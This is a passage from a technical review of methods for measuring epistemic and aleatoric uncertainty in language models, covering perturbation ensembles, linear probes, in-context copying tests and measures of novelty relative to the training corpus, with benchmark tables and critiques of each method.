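The entries of ε are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. For an input vector of length L, the noise shifts the matrix's output along each of the eight directions by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1L, and leaves the output in all other directions unchanged.

*TokUR* perturbs only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. The variants therefore weight earlier positions differently, and the method measures how much this changes the next-token prediction.

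The unperturbed model generates the response, and two noisy copies of the model are enough to score it. The usual estimator gives total, aleatoric and epistemic terms for each token. With two copies, the epistemic term cannot exceed 1 bit. The response's score is the sum over its tokens.

The paper proves that this sum is an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty about the question as a whole, meaning its average over many sampled responses equals that uncertainty. The proof assumes the responses come from the averaged distribution of the noisy copies, but they actually come from the unperturbed model, so the guarantee is only approximate.

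A less obvious assumption is that the noise changes at every token. In standard Bayesian reasoning, a single unknown set of weights generates the whole text. Suppose two equally plausible variants differ only in that one always uses British spelling and the other American. With fixed weights, the first "colour" shows which variant is right, so spelling contributes 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty to the whole text. With new weights at every token, each word whose spelling differs contributes 1 bit, so ten such words contribute 10 bits.

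The paper justifies redrawing by arguing that fixed weights are incompatible with generating text one token at a time. That claim is too strong, because one could keep the same variants throughout and, after each token, give more influence to those that predicted it well.

They also tested the assumption on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When they used the uncertainty scores to choose among many sampled solutions, redrawing the weights at each token gave higher accuracy than sharing them across tokens, for all three kinds of uncertainty. This is a good reason to redraw the weights, but it doesn't show that uncertainty accumulates in this way. A simpler explanation is that redrawing at hundreds of tokens averages out the effect of any one draw, while two fixed draws can distort the whole score.

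### How well TokUR detects wrong solutions

The main experiments tested how well each method separated wrong solutions from right ones, using four small instruction-tuned models and three sets of mathematics problems: MATH500, 1,300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 5,000 harder problems from DeepScaleR. The baselines included average log-probability, average entropy, semantic entropy, and asking the model whether its own answer was true. The two strongest baselines were usually Self-Certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and DeepConf, which combines the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

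The table gives the AUROC of TokUR's three terms and of the best baseline in each case.

| Model | Problems | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.718 |
| | GSM8K | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| | DeepScaleR | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.764 |
| | GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.833 |
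| | DeepScaleR | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MATH500 | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.750 |
| | GSM8K | 0.777 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.781 |
| | DeepScaleR | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH500 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
| | GSM8K | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.819 |
| | DeepScaleR | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.736 | 0.663 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than aleatoric and total uncertainty in only one of twelve cases, although *TokUR* presents it as a good measure of reasoning quality. Its lead in that case was 0.004, about the size of the variation between random seeds. In the other eleven cases it was the worst of the three, by as much as 0.08. An error detector would do at least as well using aleatoric uncertainty, or using total uncertainty without decomposing it.

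Most of TokUR's large lead over the baselines on the harder problems comes from adding up uncertainty over the response, whereas the log-probability, entropy, Self-Certainty and DeepConf baselines take averages. A sum grows with length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer. In the paper's own check with the 1B Llama model on MATH500, length alone scored 0.763. Summed surprisal, which needs only the original model, scored 0.794, compared with 0.806 for TokUR's total uncertainty. TokUR's total also led summed surprisal by only about 0.01 on the other two problem sets and with the 8B model.

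Averaging changes the ranking of the three terms. For the 1B model on MATH500, average epistemic uncertainty scored 0.616, compared with 0.571 for the total and 0.570 for the aleatoric part. The order was the same on DeepScaleR but reversed on GSM8K. These scores are weak, but they suggest that disagreement contains some information about errors that solution length otherwise hides.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers sampled up to 512 solutions per problem, kept the 10% with the lowest average uncertainty and took a majority vote among them. With 64 samples per MATH500 problem, the 8B model reached 60.9% accuracy with the epistemic term and 59.4% with either of the other two terms or average log-probability. The epistemic term also did best with the 1B model, at 35.4% against 33.8% for the total. On GSM8K the differences were smaller and the epistemic term sometimes did worse.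 This experiment is probably the paper's best evidence that separating out disagreement is useful, and the gain is one or two percentage points.

Factual writing should have been a better test, because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. Qwen2.5 3B wrote long factual answers, and GPT-5-mini checked the individual claims. Across all the answers, 52.4% of claims were correct. This rose to 61.5% in the half of the answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, so choosing answers by their epistemic score was worse than choosing at random. This is a poor result for a measure of missing knowledge, though one model and one dataset can't settle the matter.

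### Posterior or sensitivity

These results raise the question of whether adding noise to trained weights measures missing knowledge at all. The theory behind the estimator assumes that variants are drawn from the posterior, the distribution over weights that remain plausible given the training data. The posterior is wider in directions that the data constrain less. TokUR instead uses the same noise strength for every perturbed matrix and along all eight directions, and the data affect the variants only through the trained weights. One could describe the estimate more modestly as the sensitivity of a prediction to changes in the weights.

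A toy experiment by Liu, Benjamin and Zador illustrates the difference, although they don't use it for this purpose. They took a fifth-degree polynomial, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to its six coefficients and treated the variance of the prediction as epistemic uncertainty. At input x, that variance is

0.002² × (1 + x² + x⁴ + x⁶ + x⁸ + x¹⁰)

It is six times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0, regardless of where the training points are or how many there are. A true posterior would give less uncertainty near x = 1 if there were plenty of data there. In a neural network, the effect of noise depends partly on the data, because training affects how robust each prediction is. But the fragile predictions are not necessarily the ones that lacked data.

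The size of the estimate also depends on the noise added to the model. Liu, Benjamin and Zador found that disagreement rose with the dropout rate and took this as consistent with epistemic uncertainty, though a measure of sensitivity to noise alone would rise too. The increase also differed between models, partly because Phi-3.5-mini has dropout in three kinds of places and the Llama models have it only in attention. In *TokUR*, estimates rose sharply once the noise strength σ exceeded about 0.2. *TokUR* uses 0.1 because weaker noise added little to the epistemic score and stronger noise distorted the predictions. Changing the noise level changes the estimate but not what the model has learned, so estimates made with different noise levels are not comparable.

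Defenders have a stronger case for trained adapters. Balabanov and Linander start from a Gaussian prior centred on the pre-trained weights. They approximate the posterior by a set of narrow peaks, one for each adapter, and show that fitting this approximation amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weight changes. The variants therefore depend on the fine-tuning data. But this posterior represents uncertainty about how to adapt Mistral-7B to multiple-choice questions, and mostly leaves out uncertainty remaining from pre-training.

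Disagreement also depends on when training stops. The adapter ensemble performed best on common-sense questions after three epochs (passes through the training data). With further training, the adapters became more confident in different answers, so they disagreed more even though they had seen no new data.

A temperature test gives TokUR some support. Raising the decoding temperature clearly increased the aleatoric estimate but left the epistemic estimate almost unchanged, as it should, because a higher temperature adds randomness without removing knowledge. Using noise to create the model variants is also reasonable if they still fit the training data about as well as the original, since they then meet the usual condition for an ensemble. Training-Free Bayesianization takes a step toward meeting this condition by searching for the largest suitable variance, whereas TokUR uses σ = 0.1 throughout.

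The argument works only if someone checks the fit, and even then the noise covers only a few of the possible alternatives. It seems safest to treat TokUR's epistemic term as a sensitivity score.

### Shared blind spots

Better sampling of the weights would not reveal errors that all the variants share, as in the earlier example where they all answered "Lyon". Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention the extreme case of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token. Five such predictors would agree completely, so the estimator would count all their uncertainty as aleatoric, including the part that comes from ignoring the context.

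To measure the problem in real models, they divide a model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which is the improvement from combining the predictions of several variants, and an invisible part, which remains after combining them. They use small character-level models that they trained themselves and public model families, some of which include models that differ only in their random seed.

Both parts shrank as models grew, but the visible part shrank more slowly. For one public model family, the fitted exponents imply that making a model ten times larger reduces the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. As models grow, ensembles therefore reveal a larger share of what the models have not learned. The size of that share is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

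This partly answers an earlier worry from *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, which reported that disagreement collapses as networks grow, in experiments on both simple networks and image models. It suggested that a large network already acts like an average of many smaller ones, so two large networks would differ less than two small ones. If ignorance falls even faster than disagreement, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found for language, less disagreement does not by itself make the estimate worse.

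In their character-level models, disagreement changed little after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. This is harder for defenders of the measure to explain. If disagreement measured the uncertainty that more data can remove, we would expect it to keep falling while the models were still learning from new text. It seems to depend more on model size.

The favorable results on scale also come from models that, unlike adapters, were trained largely separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with the data in different orders. Models that separated later disagreed less. The researchers infer that LoRA ensembles, whose members separate only after pre-training, miss much of the possible diversity. The same reasoning applies to TokUR, whose variants are all close to a single finished model.

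Balabanov and Linander trained their ensemble of adapters on common-sense questions, then tested it on science and mathematics questions. Many of its wrong answers had high entropy but low disagreement, which they interpret as a lack of knowledge. The adapters seem to have shared this gap, and the standard decomposition would label most of that uncertainty aleatoric. When they trained the adapters on science and mathematics instead, disagreement was higher on new questions from those subjects than on questions from the other two datasets, probably because those subjects were hard for the model.

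Variants from separate training runs or different data share fewer errors, but models that learn from mostly the same web pages will still share some. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a model knows something. High disagreement is more informative, as long as the variants are all reasonably good.

### Cost per token

Adapters save training time and memory, but not much computation when the model is used. Balabanov and Linander's five adapters add about 17 million parameters to the model, while five full copies would need 35 billion in total. But each token must pass through the whole network once per variant, so five adapters need five passes, and the dropout estimate needed a hundred. Writing an answer with TokUR's two noisy copies takes roughly three times as much computation as with the original model alone.

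The variants can score a finished text at all positions in parallel, which is much faster than generating it token by token. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* requires the variants' predictions while the answer is still being generated, so it stores each adapter's intermediate results and computes only the newest token at each step. Even so, *TokUR* reports that repeated sampling still makes real-time use difficult and that its estimates still have high variance. Using more than two copies would reduce the variance but require more computation.

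Summed surprisal came within about 0.01 of TokUR's AUROC for detecting wrong solutions, and it needs no extra passes. But surprisal mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so it can't replace disagreement among variants for finding the positions where a model lacks knowledge. The extra passes are worthwhile only if that disagreement separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

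## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from a stronger model and from internal activations

Comparing variants of a model cannot reveal what all of them have failed to learn. A second family of methods compares the model with a stronger one, or looks for signs of missing knowledge in the original model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output.

Ahdritz and colleagues began by comparing a small model with a much larger one on the same text, using open models from 2023. If the small model is uncertain about the next token but the larger model is nearly certain, the token was predictable, so they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model is also uncertain, they call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

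### Labels from a larger model

The labelling takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and calculate the entropy of each at every position.
2. Keep only the positions where the small model's entropy falls in a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits.
3. Label a position epistemic if the larger model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric-like if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard the rest.
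4. Group the positions by the token that comes just before them. In each group, randomly discard positions from the larger class until the two classes are about equal.

For example, suppose the small model's entropy at a position is 2.4 bits. The position is labeled epistemic if the larger model's entropy there is 0.1 bits, aleatoric-like if it is 2.35 bits, and left unlabeled if it is 1.3 bits.

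The band is needed because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. On unfiltered text, a classifier could predict the larger model's entropy fairly well from the small model's entropy alone, even if it could not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Within a narrow band, the correlation almost disappears. The fourth step balances the two classes after each preceding token because a classifier might otherwise learn to look only at that token. Entropy is often high after a full stop, for instance. If 900 positions after "of" were aleatoric-like and 100 were epistemic, the balancing would discard about 800 of the 900.

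The larger model must not have memorised the text, or it would be certain even where many continuations were possible. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used about 71,600 Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data cutoff. They also used code, European Parliament proceedings and Stack Exchange discussions from the held-out parts of the Pile, a public text collection.

### Linear probes

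A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a frozen model's activations as input. At each position, every layer of LLaMA 7B outputs a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The probe computes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability:

P(epistemic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The training labels come from the larger model, but the trained probe uses only the small model. It adds almost no computation to text generation, whereas an ensemble requires several passes per token.

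The table gives the AUROC of probes trained only on Wikipedia. The last column gives the best result from thresholding the small model's entropy.

| Small / larger model | Wikipedia | Code | Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

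The entropy threshold does badly largely because the bands are designed to remove most of the information in the small model's entropy. The gap between 0.94 and 0.54 therefore does not show how much better a probe would be on ordinary text. A stronger baseline, which applied the threshold after retraining the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model, reached 0.63 for the first LLaMA pair and 0.75 for Pythia, still well below the probes.

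The task is also easier than it would be in practice, because step 3 discards the intermediate cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept them and split the positions at 1 bit, the probe's score for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83.

Without balancing, the results were much worse, because positions where the larger model is nearly certain are rare within the band. They trained networks on ordinary Wikipedia text to predict the larger model's entropy, and used them to flag positions where that entropy would be below 1 bit. A network with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the positions it flagged, but found only 14% of the positions below 1 bit. A linear network found 2%. A tool like this could highlight a few tokens worth checking, but it would miss most of the gaps in the small model's knowledge.

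### What the probes detect

The probes show that a small model's activations contain information about whether a better model would be certain. A weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract it, since adding a hidden layer to the LLaMA classifiers barely improved the scores. The information doesn't come from the preceding token alone, because a classifier that received only that token's initial embedding scored 0.54. It also isn't specific to one larger model. Probes trained on the 30B model's labels scored 0.87 on the 65B model's labels, compared with 0.88 for probes trained on the 65B labels.

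Ahdritz and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that language models internally represent different types of uncertainty, but a probe may instead detect that the text is in the middle of a name or a stock phrase, where a better model would usually be certain. Balancing by one preceding token removes only the simplest of these cues.

Their best reply is that the probes also work on code, where cues from English prose should be of little use. This is a good argument in the case of LLaMA, but the evidence from Pythia is mixed. A linear probe on an early version of Pythia 1.4B, taken after 9,000 of 143,000 training steps, scored 0.91 on Wikipedia but only 0.57 on code. High scores on the kind of text a probe was trained on can therefore come from cues that hardly transfer. In the finished Pythia model, even the first layer's activations contained enough information for the Wikipedia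 task, which also suggests that fairly simple cues explain much of the probes' success there.

The probes also don't show that a model uses this information when it predicts the next token. Testing that requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the predictions. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. It sorts features by whether they are associated with uncertain answers, wrong answers or both, then sets selected ones to zero and measures the change in accuracy and entropy. This separates uncertainty from error, but not epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The paper warns that its "pure" uncertainty features may partly encode a question's difficulty or subject.

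Activations may contain signs of uncertainty that the output lacks. Liang and colleagues describe a mathematics question on which a model's sampled answers all agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low. The hidden state (the activation vector at that point) still lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. One example is weak evidence, but it matters because disagreement and entropy miss confident errors.

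### The larger model's own ignorance

"Aleatoric-like" means only that the larger model's predictions were also uncertain. For example, one Wikipedia article in the data gives the population of Qarhd and al Fardat, a sub-district in Yemen, as 2,623. Only one figure is correct, but if neither model has learned it, the rule labels the small model's uncertainty about the digits aleatoric-like. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this class mixes positions with many acceptable continuations and positions where neither model has learned the relevant fact.

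Memorisation causes the opposite error. If the larger model has memorised a passage that could have continued in many ways, its entropy is low and the rule labels the position epistemic. Using recent articles makes this less likely, but they can still quote older texts.

The rule also leaves out confident mistakes. If the small model gave "Finland" a 99% probability after "Vänern is the largest lake in", its entropy would be far below 2 bits and the position would never enter the data. Ahdritz and colleagues assume that such cases are rare because the models are reasonably well calibrated. That is plausible for base models but risky for the tuned models that most people use.

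A still larger model would have fewer gaps in its knowledge but might also have memorised more. In the experiments, replacing the 30B model with the 65B model made little difference to the scores. The strongest existing model has no larger model to supply labels.

This last limitation matters a lot for research on new ideas, because the rule counts a position as epistemic only if some existing model is nearly certain about it. Uncertainty about the next step in an unsolved problem would usually count as aleatoric-like, even if only one step could work. The labels can identify knowledge that a small model lacks and a larger one has, but not knowledge that every model lacks.

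Ahdritz and colleagues tried to do without the larger model by writing prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Stockholm is located in" should have one answer, while "Sweden is home to" has many. They couldn't make the prompts varied enough, and the models often didn't respond to them as expected.

### The in-context learning test

They also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor any training. The in-context learning test puts a possible answer in the prompt and measures whether the model copies it:

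1. Take the most likely next tokens for the original prompt.
2. For each candidate, build a new input from the prompt followed by that candidate, then the original prompt again. Put a document separator, a special token that marks a boundary between documents, before each copy.
3. Calculate the next-token entropy at the end of each new input, and use the lowest value as the score.

A low score means that at least one hint made the model nearly certain, which counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If a model hasn't learned which country Vänern is in, it makes sense for it to copy the answer from an earlier document. But an earlier document that continues "Vänern is" with "a" gives much less information about how the next document will continue it.

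A synthetic experiment tested whether a transformer can learn to copy selectively. A model with about 100 million parameters learned to answer artificial questions with a 0 or a 1. The first bit of each question showed its type. Questions of one type had a random answer that stayed fixed throughout training, while those of the other type got a new random answer every time. In the examples shown, the trained model initially gave both answers about the same probability. When the prompt included an answer, the model raised that answer's probability for the fixed-answer question, even if the answer was wrong, but kept its prediction for the random one. A transformer can therefore learn to copy selectively, at least when the input marks the type of uncertainty, which ordinary text does not.

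On Wikipedia text, the test reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 with the LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy. The test's lowest score came when the small model was 30B and the larger one was 65B. The test is clearly worse than the probes, but it needs no labels. On Pythia it failed, with scores of 0.53 to 0.54 for all three model sizes.

The separator seems to matter. In a comparison using LLaMA 7B and 30B, a beginning-of-document marker gave 0.68, an end-of-document marker gave 0.62 and no separator gave 0.56. This is possibly because repetition is common within a single document whatever the type of uncertainty, so copying there reveals little. Pythia tended to copy everything. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that having only an end-of-text marker contributed to this failure, but they did not establish the cause.

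The content of the hint mattered less than their explanation suggests. The test still scored 0.61 with ten random tokens instead of likely candidates, so it may partly measure how readily the model repeats anything at that position. But some of its apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The test often failed where the larger model itself seemed to lack knowledge, and copying would be the right response in those cases.

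The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites this work as showing that hidden states can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without labels, but this merges two results. The probes that use hidden states need labels. The in-context learning test works without labels, but it uses only the model's outputs.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues give a similar idea a firmer mathematical basis. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it use the first answer when predicting the second. They call this "cheating", like a student looking at someone else's answer. Seeing the first answer doesn't help a model that has already learned the true distribution of answers, so if it would improve the model's prediction of the second, the model has not fully learned that distribution.

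The earlier example of the coins shows how this works. For the fair coin, one head leaves the probability of a second head at 50%. For the two biased coins that the model cannot tell apart (90% and 10% heads), the probability of two heads in a row is

½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41

The probability of a second head after a first is therefore 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Johnson and colleagues define the epistemic variance of an answer y as

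V(y) = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

This is 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the indistinguishable ones. In the second case, the true probability of heads is always 0.4 away from the model's 0.5, and 0.4² is also 0.16. They prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared distance between its probabilities and the true ones.

The proof does not assume that the model is capable of fitting the data, so the method can account for errors that an ensemble misses because all its members make them. In one experiment, models had to predict how human annotators would divide over the labels for ambiguous images. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the true error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its true error rose to 0.148. The better of two pair-trained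 models estimated its error at 0.054 on the original task and 0.153 on the harder one, and its true errors were 0.052 and 0.150.

They also trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". There were many correct responses to each request, including the digit itself, its spelling and whether it was even. They scored each response by the ratio

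C(y) = p(y) / p(y after seeing y)

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of responses that the true process would never produce is at most 1 minus the average C. In the experiment, the rate of false statements was usually slightly below that bound. Filtering by C worked as well as or better than filtering by log-probability or by clustering answers with the same meaning. The guarantee depends on calibration, which even this small model did not fully achieve. C can never exceed 1 in a calibrated model, but some malformed responses had values around 10,000.

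The main obstacle is the training data. The method needs two independent answers to the same question, but most long passages on the web have only one continuation. For mathematical reasoning, one could ask two experts to write the next step from the same point, but this would be expensive.

### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, work with a finished model and a few hundred labelled answers. They define total uncertainty at a position as the average surprisal when tokens come from the true distribution P* and the model predicts P:

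−Σ P* log P = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Since the true distribution is unknown, they replace it with the prediction of the same model given the best possible prompt. They prove that the divergence between the two versions is at most

2 ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

where W is the model's output matrix, and h and h* are the final hidden states with the actual and the ideal prompt. This is only an upper limit. If the hidden states are very close, epistemic uncertainty must be low, but a large distance does not prove that it is high.

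The ideal hidden state is also unknown, so Bakman and colleagues guess which differences from it would matter when a model answers questions about a given document. They choose three features: relying on the document, understanding it, and being honest. They find the direction for honesty by running the model with the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar" and comparing the activations. Similar pairs of prompts give the other two directions. They then use 256 answers labelled right or wrong to choose the layers and fit one weight per feature.

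After these steps, the score is only weakly linked to the original definition. It is effectively a small classifier for wrong answers, and the experiments test only whether it detects them. The theory is about single positions, but the score averages the activations over the whole answer, so the experiments don't show whether it works at single positions.

The method detects errors well but inconsistently. It had the highest AUROC in four of the nine combinations of three models and three question sets. It did best on questions that combine several Wikipedia passages, where it scored 0.78 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. On questions about long stories, it scored 0.65 with a Mistral model, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. Bakman and colleagues attribute that result to stories that exceeded or strained the model's context window.

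### Hidden states and the paths not taken

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measures how much the choice of token at each position affects the final answer. The method tries alternative tokens at each position, generates many completions and records their final answers. This gives an outcome distribution, the probability of each final answer from that point on. Analysing a single response can take millions of generated tokens.

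In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the outcome distribution can be predicted with much less computation from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained linear probes on the model's solutions to ten algebra questions and measured the error as a KL divergence. The probes' error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always putting all the probability on the most common answer. Some of the probes' accuracy could come from the text alone, because a half-written solution often indicates what its answer will be. They therefore ran Gemma 2 2B on the same text and trained probes on its activations, which gave an error of 0.19.

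Most of the information therefore seems to be available from the text. Llama's own activations seem to add somewhat more, but this is uncertain. Gemma is the smaller model and may process the text less well. The held-out data also came from other token positions in the same questions, and neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions.

In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues changed the model's activations to steer it towards a chosen answer. They averaged the activations from 500 solutions that led to that answer, subtracted the average from 500 that did not, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. In a question about the profit on a book, this steered the model towards the correct answer fairly often before it wrote the word "loss", but almost never afterwards.

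Across positions in this solution, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the unsteered model's probability of still reaching the correct answer, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has settled on an answer. This is plausible, but a single sharp drop in both quantities could produce much of the correlation. The researchers also picked the four questions because the model's most common answer appeared in only 40–60% of samples.

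*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) also found that activations at intermediate reasoning steps help predict what a model will do later. However, the features that predicted future behaviour differed from those researchers usually use for steering. Success at steering and at prediction may therefore be evidence of different things.

None of this directly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a problem has one right answer, a divided outcome distribution indicates something that a better model would get right, and different wordings that lead to the same answer don't affect the distribution. But the distribution would be divided for a question with several acceptable answers even if the model had nothing left to learn.

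### Candidate tokens that contradict each other

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) uses only the next-token probabilities and some word statistics. If a model has written "$1," and divides its probability between "699" and "499", the price is uncertain, and the paper treats this uncertainty as epistemic. It treats uncertainty as aleatoric when only the wording is open, as when the model has written "$1,699 with" and divides its probability between "an" and "the".

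Other methods use a separate language model to detect contradictions. Dentan and colleagues instead count which tokens most often appear directly before or after each candidate in Wikipedia. If two candidates have the same frequent neighbours, they can probably replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. It then calculates a form of entropy that partly merges candidates that do not contradict each other. For example, two of ten candidates might each have a probability of 1/2. With the method's diffusion parameter at 0.3, one of the recommended values, the score is then 1 bit if all ten contradict each other and 0.66 bits if none do.

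They tested the method on 9,359 claims from 16 models in four languages. A slower method, CCP, was slightly better overall. But when flagging only the most suspicious claims, to find up to 20% of the false ones, the new method had an average precision of 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. The new method added 5.6% to text generation time, while comparable versions of CCP added 46% even with a graphics processor.

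Much of the method's success comes from ordinary entropy, since the area under the full precision–recall curve was 0.452 with the token probabilities alone and 0.476 with the contradiction scores added.

Contradiction is also an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. "Heads" and "tails" contradict each other after "The coin landed on", but no amount of training would let a model predict a fair toss. The method suits factual claims because at least one of two conflicting claims is usually wrong. In mathematical reasoning, conflicting tokens can both be correct. For example, a proof by cases can start with either the even numbers or the odd ones. "Even" and "odd" probably have similar neighbours, so the score could be high even though either choice would work.

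## What makes a token or a reasoning step new to a trained model

Whether new reasoning steps are more uncertain depends partly on what "new" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and a step can be new in one sense but not another.

A step is new to the corpus if the model's training text does not contain it. A common measure is the longest match at each position, which is the length of the longest stretch of text that ends there and also occurs in the training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate it using letters instead of tokens, with a toy corpus that contains only "hello" and "world". The longest matches at the five letters of "lloyd" are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, because "llo" occurs in "hello", "y" occurs in neither word and "d" occurs in "world". They also calculate n-novelty, the share of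 a text's n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that the corpus lacks. For "lloyd", this rises from one in five for single letters to two in three for sequences of three letters.

A step is new to a model if the model rarely or never produces it. One can measure this by the probability the model gives the step, or by how often the step appears in samples. Either figure applies only to one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights from one point in training) and one choice of decoding settings. The softmax function never outputs exactly zero, so no text is impossible under pure sampling, but nucleus sampling makes some texts impossible. If a step never appears in n samples, one can conclude only that its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is 2.3% for 128 samples and 0.3% for 1,024.

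A step is new to the world if nobody knew it before. People test this by comparing the step with the human record, usually through a literature search and expert judgment. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new.

A theorem from a journal that the training data left out is new to the corpus but not to the world. A fact that appears in only one training document may still be new to the model, because one example barely raised its probability.

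### Familiar tokens in new combinations

A single token is hardly ever new in any of these senses, because the vocabulary is fixed and the training text contains nearly all of it. But a token can be new in its context, and a longer sequence or an idea can also be new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 6.25 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, about 19 million times the 334 billion tokens in the Pile. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but far more of them are sensible than any corpus could hold.

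Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole text is

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 7 in 10 billion. Someone who sampled a million texts would almost certainly never see this one. Yet no position was very uncertain. Each token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and if the remaining 10% goes to a single alternative, the entropy at each position is 0.47 bits. Greedy decoding would even write this text every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one.

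The low probability of an exact wording is therefore weak evidence that the idea behind it is new to the model. If 100 million different wordings express the same argument, each with a probability of 7 in 10 billion, the argument appears in about 7% of samples. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by dividing all possible solutions to a problem into approaches. For example, one approach to proving a formula for a sum might be induction, and another might be a generating function. The probability of an approach is the total probability of the solutions that use it.

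Choraria and colleagues split a model's epistemic uncertainty about a problem into two parts. "Breadth" is the mismatch between the approaches the model picks and those an ideal model would pick. "Depth" is how much worse the model carries out each workable approach than the ideal model would. An approach can be new to a model because the model almost never starts on it, even if it could carry it out well. These definitions are hard to apply, since the ideal model is unavailable and people can disagree about where one approach ends and another begins. In their experiments, Choraria and colleagues used token probabilities to pick out varied solution openings, which they acknowledge may not be different approaches.

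### Newness and uncertainty can vary separately

The table gives an example of each combination, using "new" in the sense of absent from the training text.

| | The model is nearly certain | The model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "Version 2.0" in a standard software licence | The birth year of a minor poet whom one training document mentions |
| New | The rest of an invented surname when it appears again in a letter | The first step of an attempt to prove an open conjecture |

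The invented surname is easy to predict because the model can copy it from earlier in the letter. Similarly, a long multiplication may involve numbers that no document has combined, but a model that has learned the procedure can be nearly certain of every digit. The poet's birth year is the opposite case, because the year is a familiar string but the model has not learned that the poet was born then. The uncertainty about the conjecture could be both epistemic and aleatoric, because the model may lack the key idea and several first steps may also work.

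A single token is new to a model if it has high surprisal, meaning that the model gave it a low probability. Since entropy is average surprisal, such tokens tend to come from high-entropy positions regardless of what the model knows. If a study defines new steps by their low probability, a finding that they are more uncertain mostly follows from the definition. Testing whether new steps are more uncertain requires a measure of newness that does not come from the same probabilities, such as a search of the training text.

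### How much of a model's text is new to its corpus

Merrill and colleagues searched the whole Pile for text generated by the eight Pythia models trained on it. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date. Each sample had 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

| Length of sequence | New to the corpus, Pythia 12B | New to the corpus, human text |
|---|---|---|
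| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

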